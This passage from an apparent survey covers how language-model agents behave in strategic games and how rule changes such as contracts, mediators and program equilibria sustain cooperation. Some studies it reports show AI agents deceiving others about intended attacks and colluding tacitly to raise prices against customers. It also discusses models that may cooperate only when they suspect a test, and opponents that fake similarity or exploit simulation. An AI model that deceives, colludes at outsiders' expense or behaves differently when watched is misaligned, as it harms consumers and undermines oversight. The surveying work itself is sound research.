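In a further experiment on six of the models, Cobben and colleagues added to each prompt a few sentences describing one of five arrangements: a message from the other party, a contract binding the other party, a contract with penalties, a side payment, or a mediator's advice. Without these additions, the models reached the best joint outcome in 62% of scenarios. All five arrangements raised this rate on average, from 3 percentage points for the contract binding the other party to 31 for the mediator's advice.

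The mediator result does not show that the models reason strategically. The added text says that a respected expert recommends a particular action, which is the model's part in a good joint outcome, so a model would improve simply by following advice in its prompt. The method also requires somebody to know the good outcome in advance, which is often the difficult part.

The contract and the message made crashes in Chicken more common, raising them from 6% of games to 38% and 26% respectively. Both told the model that the other player would cooperate. This gives a selfish player no reason to change its behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it gives the player a reason to drive straight, which is the best reply to someone who will swerve. Both copies of the model received the same assurance, and many acted on it. A real contract would have held both players to their promise, but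 here each player's promise was only a sentence in the other's prompt.

Penalties and side payments change a game's payoffs, and a large enough penalty makes cooperation an equilibrium. Cobben and colleagues report slightly less equilibrium play under both, but they measured it against the equilibria of the original game, so their figures don't show that the models became less strategic.

### Cooperation over several rounds

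In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) used Gemini Pro, apparently version 3.1, in two games where players choose amounts. One is the Cournot game, the standard model of firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. With two players, each player's payoff is its own output times (15 − total output). At the Nash equilibrium, both produce 5 and get 25. If both cut output to 3.75, each gets about 28, but either could then get almost 32 by raising its output to 5.625, which would leave the other with about 21.

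When the prompt told agents to maximise their payoff for the current round only, they played the equilibrium. Over several rounds with a known end, selfish and fully rational players should do the same. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, so nobody has a reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The models didn't play this way. In one run, both began at 5, one agent dropped to 4, the other followed, and by round 5 both were at 3.75. Near the end the cooperation unravelled, with one agent producing 4.5 in round 9 and playing its exact best reply in the final round. (Between rival producers, such restraint would be collusion.)

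The other game is an auction for shares of a fixed resource, in which each agent pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it. If two agents both value the whole resource at 2, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the resource but gains 0.9. The models moved towards these low bids.

Yao and colleagues describe this as a tendency to cooperate, but their experiment mainly shows that Gemini can carry out a cooperative strategy without a channel for messages, not that it would choose one unprompted. The prompt they print for the cooperative auction runs nearly states the strategy. It explains that everyone gains if all bids fall together, sets a low-bid state as the goal, and advises punishing anyone who takes advantage. When the prompt mentioned only the number of rounds and the total payoff, agents changed their actions slowly, and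 the result depended on where they started.

Yao and colleagues also try to describe the departure from equilibrium mathematically. They suppose that an agent maximises

own payoff + θ × (others' payoffs) − (γ/2) × (squared differences between its action and the others' actions)

θ is the weight an agent puts on other players' welfare, and γ is its dislike of unequal actions. If both are 0, the agent plays its ordinary best reply. Two identical agents with θ = 1 produce the best joint outcome. If γ is 0, an agent that produces 4 when its opponent produces 5 has a θ of 0.4. In the runs, θ rose as the players made concessions and fell after a betrayal and as the end approached.

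A designer could use a departure this regular, but the evidence for it is thin. Each observed action gives one equation for two unknowns, so Yao and colleagues have to fix one weight to calculate the other. They also found limits to the pattern. Cooperation broke down suddenly when one player valued the good much more than the other, and groups acted erratically when they could see only the total of everyone's actions, even though a player needs only that total to work out its own payoff.

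### Lying over a shared resource

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci et al., 2026) describes a shared-resource game played by 20 copies of GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025. Each agent has industrial, green and military capacity and can attack its neighbours to steal their industry. Industry and military power that isn't offset use up a common biosphere, and if it runs out, everyone loses. The experimenters falsely told the agents that green capacity could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the damage.

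In some versions, agents could announce whom they would attack next. Bhandary and colleagues counted a lie whenever an agent's later action differed from its announcement, and they found that agents lied even when the prompt did not permit deception. Agents lied more often when the prompt permitted it, mostly through bluffs and diversions rather than surprise attacks on agents they had promised not to attack. This measure probably overstates deception, because an agent may announce an attack honestly and then change its plan as the situation shifts.

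Lying in this game is consistent with the theory. Agents lose nothing by making announcements, and an agent that benefits from misleading an enemy has no reason to be truthful. More surprisingly, announcements helped preserve the biosphere. With them, the share of runs in which it collapsed fell from 40% to 7%, and the amount left at the end rose from 26% to 42% of its starting level. But attacks became slightly more common, and the share of individual agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%.

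Outcomes improved further when agents had a record of who had kept their word, and no run with this record ended in collapse. The best results came when agents had both the record and permission to lie, so honesty and good outcomes were not simply linked. Bhandary and colleagues contrast their game with earlier work by Piatti and colleagues (2024), whose agents shared a renewable resource without any fighting and used less of it when they could talk.

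### A theorem about agents that learn

All these results leave open what happens if agents interact for a very long time. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that under certain conditions they end up near a Nash equilibrium without special training. In simplified form, the conditions are:

- The same agents play the same game for ever, value later payoffs less than earlier ones, and see every action.
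- Each agent has a finite list of strategies that its opponents might be using, the true one is on the list, and the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- The evidence eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would call for a different response from the true one.
- The agent draws one strategy from the list according to its current beliefs, and carries out the best response to it.

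The theorem also excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, that have no equilibrium without randomising.

The last condition replaces the usual assumption that agents respond perfectly to everything they believe. Kang considers random sampling a better description of language models, and shows that agents lose little payoff by sampling once their beliefs have settled. Suppose an agent gives 90% probability to one strategy and 10% to another. Two independent draws would differ with probability 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most 0.18 by responding to a single draw instead of its full beliefs. This loss shrinks towards zero as evidence accumulates. The agents' forecasts of one another also become accurate, and agents that respond almost optimally to accurate forecasts are close to an equilibrium. With probability 1, they get there in a finite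 number of rounds, but the theorem gives no upper bound on that number.

Requiring the true strategy to be on the list is demanding. An opponent that is also learning still counts as following one fixed strategy, because its learning method determines what it does after every possible history, so the agent's list must include that method. Researchers can easily arrange this in a laboratory, but it is much harder among agents built by strangers.

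Even where the theorem applies, the agents may reach a bad equilibrium. In the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent defection is an equilibrium. If the players care enough about the future, so is cooperation backed by a threat to punish defectors. The theorem doesn't determine which one the agents will reach. Kang also proves that agents converge to an equilibrium of the single round if they only predict the next move and respond to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation.

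Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from 2026, with two copies playing five games for at least 200 rounds. The table gives the results for rounds 190 to 200 when the agents knew the payoffs:

| Procedure | Actions fit some equilibrium | Actions follow the cooperative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, reasoning switched off | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% in all five |
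| Predict the next move, then act | 100% in all five | 0% in all five |
| Infer the opponent's strategy, then plan | 100% in all five | 99.5% to 100% |

The middle column is an easy test because both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as correct in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so two copies that always make the same choice get a perfect score. The right-hand column is more informative because the prompt described the cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect it from the other. Without the planning procedure, the agents still never followed that strategy. With the procedure, the model chose from a prepared list of opponent strategies, and simulations then determined the best response. Much of the strategic reasoning therefore happened outside the model, so the result is weak evidence that off-the-shelf agents reach good equilibria by themselves.

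Kang's test is also the cleanest comparison here of the same model with and without reasoning. Asking the model to predict before acting corrected its play in the one game where its direct answers failed, a market where a seller can pass off poor goods, but didn't produce cooperation. When the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy experience, prediction lowered the fit with equilibrium in two games. *GT-HarmBench* shows no simple relationship between reasoning and cooperation either. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which don't reason at length before answering, cooperated more than most of the reasoning models, but Claude Opus 4.5, a reasoning model, cooperated most of all.

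### How far the experiments can be trusted

Sensitivity to wording is the most serious problem, since a result obtained with one prompt may not hold for another. Models do answer mostly consistently when the prompt stays the same. Cobben and colleagues ran 13 models five times on a sample of scenarios, and 92% of the answers matched the model's most common one for that scenario. A company can therefore learn something useful by testing its agents with the instructions they will actually receive, but it would have to repeat the tests whenever those instructions changed.

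The models have also certainly read about the Prisoner's Dilemma. When a model defects in a game shown only as a table of payoffs, it may be recalling the textbook answer rather than reasoning. Presenting the game as a story without technical terms only partly solves this, because GPT-5.1 could still name the underlying game in 96% of cases. Agents will draw on the same training in real work, so this recall is worth measuring for situations that look like textbook games. It gives less reason to expect equilibrium play in unfamiliar situations, which the biosphere game tests better than another Prisoner's Dilemma would.

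The models had nothing at stake in any of these experiments. Human subjects can take home a few dollars, but a prompted model gains nothing from a high score, and describing a catastrophe in the prompt does not make the stakes real. Training is a closer equivalent to paying human subjects, because payoffs shape the behaviour of an agent that developers reward for profit over millions of interactions. Such an agent could end up much nearer to the selfish equilibrium than the same model following a prompt, but none of the four studies tested this.

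A model might cooperate to make a good impression if it suspects that it is being tested. Cobben and colleagues used another model to search 2,666 samples of written reasoning for signs of such suspicion, and it flagged nine. This suggests that the models rarely expressed suspicion openly. But the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning for half of the ten models, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

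A more general objection is that game theory assumes too much rationality. People don't reason through a thousand steps, and language models evidently don't maximise one fixed set of payoffs. One reply is that the theory needs less rationality than critics suppose, since simple learners can reach an equilibrium through experience and Kang's agents never respond perfectly. The models here also reacted to incentives roughly as expected, becoming more selfish when they saw the payoffs and when the last round approached. Nobody could have forecast from equilibrium analysis alone that Claude Opus 4.5 would cooperate in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories. But a designer could have foreseen that promising each driver in Chicken that the other would swerve would probably cause crashes.

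## Which changes to the rules make cooperation stable?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 and 0 if only one defects), cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. A player that cooperates with probability p, against an opponent that cooperates with probability q, therefore expects

1 + 3q − p

In a single round between strangers, q does not depend on p, so a selfish player sets p to 0. New rules can help by making q depend on p, so that cooperation brings cooperation in return, or by changing the payoffs so that defection is no longer the better choice.

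### Repetition

Suppose the players expect to meet again, and each values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and can also stand for the chance of a next round. A player using the grim-trigger strategy cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever.

If both players use it, each gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ). A player that defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Neither player gains by defecting as long as

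3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, so γ, the chance of another round, must be at least 1/3. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5 instead of 4, γ would have to be at least 1/2.

The threat of punishment is believable because neither player gains by cooperating alone once both have started to defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the more famous tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, is not an equilibrium in this stricter sense. The players must also not know which round will be the last, or cooperation unravels.

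Grim trigger is one case of a general result called the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, a repeated game has equilibria with almost any average payoffs the game can produce, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player that always defects never gets less. So there is an equilibrium in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates in only 60% of rounds. Row averages 1.8 and Column 3.4, and Row accepts this because it would otherwise average only 1.

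Having so many equilibria creates a new problem, because the players may expect different ones. If Row expects equal treatment and Column expects the 60% arrangement, Row will treat Column's first defection as a breach and start punishing. Both then get 1 per round, although each was following its part of a cooperative equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this selection problem important and understudied, and they cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection. They also describe a model of players on a social network in which, as conditions gradually change, the set of players that can sustain cooperation suddenly drops from everyone to no one. Repetition also can't support cooperation in games that happen only once, such as a nuclear war.

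### Contracts, mediators and disarmament

A contract can make cooperation stable in a single round. Suppose both players sign an agreement that a player who defects owes the other an amount t. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | t, 4 − t |
| **Row defects** | 4 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If t is more than 1, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Once both have signed, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, so there is no selection problem. This works only if someone can see who defected and collect the payment, the players have something to pay with that both value, and both sign. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that unilateral promises of payment will not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so later designs require the other players to accept a contract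 before it takes effect.

A mediator can make cooperation stable without payments. Each player may hand its decision to a third party that has published its plan. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that one. Against an opponent that delegates, a player gets 3 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on its own. Against an opponent that keeps control, delegating has the same result as defecting, so delegating is never worse than the alternatives. However, both players have to trust the mediator to follow its plan, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium because neither player gains by being the only one to delegate.

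Disarmament requires neither payments nor a third party, but each player must be able to give up options permanently and visibly. Giving up defection in one step fails, because if Row does it first, Column can defect and collect 4. Players might instead take turns limiting how often they defect. Row commits to defecting at most 90% of the time, Column then commits to at most 80%, and so on. Each 10-point reduction lowers the conceding player's payoff by 0.1 and raises the other's by 0.3, so conceding is worthwhile if enough concessions follow. Neither player has a reason to make a concession that both know is the last, but if the steps keep shrinking, there need not be a last one. If each step is half the size of the one before, continuing is always worthwhile, and if the steps shrink more slowly, both players can get closer to full cooperation.

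Conitzer and Oesterheld report a folk theorem for disarmament of this kind, and suggest that AI systems could disarm by taking turns committing lines of code that rule out certain behaviour. When players can only delete whole actions, disarmament sometimes can't succeed, and determining whether it can is computationally hard in general. Each side must also be able to verify the other's last step before taking the next one.

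Tewolde and colleagues bring several of these results together. If some combination of actions is better for every player than a given Nash equilibrium, then contracts and mediators each have an equilibrium with those better payoffs. When further rounds are likely enough, the same is true of repetition and of reputation systems, in which agents change partners but can see one another's records. The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria under any of the four sets of rules, so everyone may still defect and reject any contract or mediator on offer.

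### Programs that read each other

Unlike people, software agents can show each other their source code. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by AI. Each prefers to clean up its own town, but both would do better if both gave to fighting climate change. Donors might well insist that such funds publish their code.

In a program game, each principal submits a program that reads the other program's code and then chooses an action. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed a simple program for the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both principals submit this program, each gets 3. A principal that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games, so these too have many equilibria, including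 some with lopsided payoffs.

The exact-copy program is fragile, because an extra space in one of the files makes both sides defect. A program could avoid this by running its opponent's program and copying its choice, but two such programs would run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) prevents this endless loop with randomness. With a small probability e, the program cooperates regardless of its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's choice. Each simulation has a chance e of ending the chain, so the chain eventually stops.

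Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p, both in the simulation and in reality. The program then cooperates with probability q = e + (1 − e)p. Putting this into the payoff formula gives the opponent

1 + 3[e + (1 − e)p] − p = 1 + 3e + (2 − 3e)p

The program cooperates unconditionally with probability e, and the opponent cooperates with probability p. If e is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff increases with p, so its best reply is to cooperate fully, for a payoff of 3. With e at 1%, an opponent that always defects gets only 1.03. If e is above 2/3, the program cooperates so often regardless of what the opponent does that defecting gives the opponent a higher payoff.

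The program responds only to the opponent's behaviour, so differences in spacing or style do no harm. But the opponent must not be able to recognise the simulation, or it could cooperate there, defect in reality and usually collect 4. Simulation also takes time. Caspar Oesterheld, who devised the program, agreed in an interview (Filan, 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*) that it takes about 1/e steps on average, or 100 when e is 1%, though software that recognised the pattern could skip most of them. The program also cooperates with opponents that would have cooperated anyway, even though it would have gained 1 more by defecting. Oesterheld was not sure how bad this is, since an opponent that seems to cooperate unconditionally may be part of a cleverer strategy.

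With more than two players, the simulations multiply. If a program simulates two opponents, each simulation sets off almost two more on average, and the process may never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. The paper recovers a folk theorem this way, and proves that without shared randomness, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

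A program can also base its choice on a proof. In the simplest version that Oesterheld described to Filan, the program searches for a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and cooperates if it finds one. When the opponent is a copy of the program, the two halves of that statement are equivalent, so the proof is easy. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, constructs programs that instead try to prove outright that the opponent cooperates, and defect if they can't.

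This works because of Löb's theorem, even though it looks circular for each program to wait for a proof about the other. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself. Both programs find this proof and cooperate. Andrew Critch later showed that the argument still works if the programs check only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

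These programs don't need identical code, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. But the designer has to choose the right statement for them to try to prove. If two programs each defect when they find a proof that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise, the same logic leads both to defect.

### Playing against a copy

Two customers on opposite sides of a deal may have bought the same AI model. Even if neither copy can see any code, each may know that it is facing a copy of itself. Decision theorists disagree about what a copy should do in this situation.

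On the evidential view, an agent should choose the action with the best expected outcome, counting the choice itself as evidence. Exact copies with the same input and no randomness make the same choice, so an agent facing its copy can expect 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. If the opponent makes the same choice only 90% of the time, the agent expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 from defecting. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff whenever the choices match more than two thirds of the time. Agents that reason this way also do better against their copies than agents that don't.

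On the causal view, an agent should consider only what its action brings about. The copy runs on another machine, and nothing this agent does will change the copy's choice. If the copy cooperates, defecting yields 4 instead of 3. If the copy defects, defecting yields 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to know which one it is in. Cooperating to get good news about the copy is like avoiding the doctor because healthy people rarely go, which does nothing for one's health. Pairs of cooperators score higher than pairs of defectors because each cooperator has a cooperative opponent, and each could have scored 1 more by defecting.

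Philosophers have argued about this since 1969 without settling it. The answer matters less to a developer that supplies both copies, because its choice of code causes what both do. Even on the causal view, such a developer should prefer a model that cooperates with itself if it wants both customers to do well. An agent that might be in a simulation can also have a causal reason to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which one player can send another $10, which is tripled, and the second player may then return some of the $30. The second player would normally keep everything. But if the first player might be simulating the second to decide whether to send the money, returning a good share in the simulation causes the real payment.

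*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines an equilibrium concept based on similarity. Each player assumes that if it changes its strategy, the other player will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player that switches from cooperation to defection gains 1 and expects to lose 3b, so cooperation is stable when b is above 1/3. This threshold is lower than the earlier two thirds because an opponent that doesn't copy the switch keeps cooperating, whereas in the 90% example a mismatch meant doing the opposite. The paper also finds that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate.

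### Agreeing on a better game

In some games, the players can make binding agreements and still fail to agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken as their example:

| | Column dares | Column swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Row dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Row swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Column can also concede, which gives Row 8 and Column 0. Conceding is always worse for Column than swerving, so normally nobody would expect it. If the players can transfer payoffs, Column could concede and they could split the 8. But no split will satisfy both players if each is confident that the other will swerve, because each then expects 5 and will not accept less, and 8 is not enough to give both of them 5.

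A safe Pareto improvement is a commitment that leaves no player worse off, and at least one better off in some case, however the original game would have gone. Here each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and a binding agreement turns the two words into actions and payments:

| | Column writes "dare" | Column writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Row writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
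| **Row writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

In three of the cells, Column concedes and the players divide the 8 as shown. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives keep the same proportions, and players who reason only from payoffs should write down whatever they would have done in the original game. They can still disagree about who will win, but the expected loss from a clash is much smaller. The winner gets 5 as before, and the loser gets 3 instead of 1.

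Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such improvements exist in essentially every game that is not constant-sum, if the players can also sell outsiders a financial contract tied to the result. But the players must be able to make binding commitments and check that they were kept, and they must play the two games in the same way. That last assumption is doubtful for current language models, because their play depends heavily on a game's wording.

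The ability to make commitments can also be dangerous. In ordinary Chicken, a player that visibly throws away its steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both have a reason to do it first. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that transparency can reduce or increase this danger. Monitoring may reveal a dangerous commitment in time to stop it, but a player also has more reason to throw away the wheel if others can see it.

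### Trying the rules on language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas against one another in every combination, with instructions to maximise their own points. In the repetition and reputation conditions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. In the contract and mediator conditions, each agent proposed a contract or mediator, the agents voted on the proposals, and they then decided whether to use the winning one.

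The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The right-hand column comes from a simulated population in which models that scored above average became more common.

| Rules | All models equally common | After selection for high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners' partners | 23% | not measured |
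| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In the original games, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Contracts and mediators made cooperation much more common, and under these rules selection for selfish success increased it instead of destroying it. Unlike the contracts in *GT-HarmBench*, these contracts changed the points the agents received, so the evidence is stronger. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. Mediators did less well at first, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen.

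Reputation worked badly, although in theory it can sustain cooperation as well as the other rule changes. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, so a good record brought no advantage. They also cooperated less when further rounds were more likely, even though this gave them more reason to cooperate. Extra information about other agents' past partners made the results slightly worse.

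The software always carried out the contracts and mediators' plans, so the experiment shows that capable models can use reliable institutions but offers little evidence about how to build them. Each combination had only three runs, so the averages are more trustworthy than the results of any single match-up. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that cooperation among agents can harm outsiders, as when repeated contact keeps prices high.

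Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave agents each other's code. They first tested whether models could understand such code. Given one of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model had to predict whether that strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced by a meaningless string.

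Copies of the open model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play for them, and each could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. Some had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did little better than their opponents. In simulated selection on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, pure payoff maximisers took over from any starting mix.

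These results are limited evidence about program equilibrium, because each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could respond to the opponent's moves without reading any code. Most programs did this. Inspection of the opponent's code during play was most common at the start and fell sharply as the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat. A one-round game would be a stronger test, because reading code would be the only way to make cooperation conditional.

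### When there is no readable code

One objection is that modern AI agents are not short programs. A developer could publish a language model's weights, but nobody can tell from these billions of numbers whether the model will cooperate. Its choice also depends on its prompt, its tools and random sampling. Cooper and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, which rules out the proof-based programs for now.

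An agent can simulate its opponent without understanding how it works, but it needs the opponent's model, its full prompt and enough computing time to run it repeatedly. A negotiating agent's prompt might contain the highest price its principal would pay, and few principals would reveal that. A trusted third party could run the simulations instead, but then everyone would depend on it.

An agent can also write a short program and let it decide, as Kimi K2 did. Others can read the program even though they cannot inspect the agent that wrote it. This works only if the agent cannot override the program afterwards, so someone has to control what runs.

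Models could also judge each other's policies without proof, which is a looser requirement. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters to do this. The judgments can be imperfect. Suppose a model recognises both cooperators and defectors correctly with probability a, and cooperates only with those it takes for cooperators. An opponent that cooperates instead of defecting raises its chance of receiving cooperation from 1 − a to a. This adds 3(2a − 1) to its expected payoff, while the act of cooperating subtracts 1. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if a is above 2/3, and o4-mini's 84% on disguised code would be enough if it were equally accurate on both types. However, people wrote those strategies to win tournaments, not to fool a language model. Accuracy could be much lower on code designed to look cooperative.

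Finally, agents might condition on a measure of similarity instead of each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), neural networks receive only a number measuring how different their opponent is. The method first trains each network to do well against both a copy of itself and a randomly generated network. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is meant to produce cooperation with copies and defection against dissimilar opponents. The networks don't have to interpret each other, but they depend on the number being accurate. An opponent that could fake a high similarity score would get a payoff of 4 by defecting while the network cooperates.

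## When is cooperation between AI agents itself the failure?

The rules in the previous section help players reach outcomes that suit them. For sellers who are supposed to compete, that means a high price at their customers' expense.

### Two firms and their customers

Suppose two firms sell the same product, have no costs and choose how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output. This is the Cournot game Gemini played earlier, with 12 in place of 15.

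| | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| Joint monopoly | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 | 18 |
| One firm breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 | 28.1 |

If the two firms jointly act as a monopolist instead of competing, their combined profit rises by 4 and their customers' gain falls by 14. The customers' gain is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Competition here means the Nash equilibrium, in which each firm produces 4. If one firm produces 4, the other earns q × (8 − q) from producing q, which is highest when q is 4.

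Each firm is tempted to break ranks, because its best reply to an output of 3 is 4.5, which pays 20.25. Grim trigger can remove the temptation, as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a breach leads to competition forever after, neither firm gains from one as long as

18/(1 − γ) ≥ 20.25 + 16γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ ≥ 2.25/4.25, or about 0.53. Sellers that reprice every hour value the next round almost as much as the current one, so they meet this condition easily.

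Researchers measure how far a market has moved towards monopoly with the collusion index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. If both firms produce 3.5, each earns 17.5 and the index is 0.75. But the index can be low even when prices are high. If both firms produce 2, the price is 8, which is above the monopoly price, and they lose so many sales that each earns only 16 and the index is 0.

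### Q-learning sellers and German petrol stations

The first widely discussed evidence came from Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning seller keeps a table of the profit it expects from each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the table based on what it earns. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had such sellers compete, and prices rose above the competitive level without communication. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the sellers had learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Other researchers have argued that similar prices can arise simply because the sellers explore too little.

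Many other learning algorithms end up competing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, prices were roughly competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB and in 5 of the 7 with it.

Assad and colleagues (2024) provide evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary of their main result, margins in places with two competing stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software merely forecast demand better, we would expect a station to benefit from adopting it alone. But stations choose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, and it doesn't show how the software kept margins up.

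### Language models that set prices

Q-learning sellers need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, asked whether language models, which have neither problem, would also collude. They had two GPT-4 agents run rival firms for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of both firms' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It couldn't send messages, and it didn't know the demand formula or whether its rival was a person or a program.

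Both prompts instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit. The first also included an instruction not to do anything to undermine profitability. The second included a statement that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to higher prices than the second, and to total profits close to those of a monopoly.

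In a 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues tested the first prompt again with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly, and the collusion index, based on profits, was about 0.43. So a much more capable model still colluded, though less than GPT-4.

The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent raised its price slightly, by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

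The agents' punishments were also mild. Under the first prompt, a 10-cent price cut by a rival was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the agent in the next period. Under the second prompt, the agent's cut was about 0.2 cents. When the two prompts competed against each other, the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting earned more than its rival.

### Does collusion survive variety?

The sellers in most of these experiments were near-identical copies, but real firms will use different models, goals and data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these one at a time. They used a small open model from the DeepSeek-R1 family in essentially the same market, with ten runs per condition. Patient sellers had a discount factor of 0.95, and impatient ones considered only the current period. The last column below is calculated from the market's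 demand formula, assuming both sellers charged the average price.

| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Approximate collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% | 0.9 |
| Both patient, one a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 0.9 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 0.4 |
| Both impatient | $1.47 | 0% | 0 |

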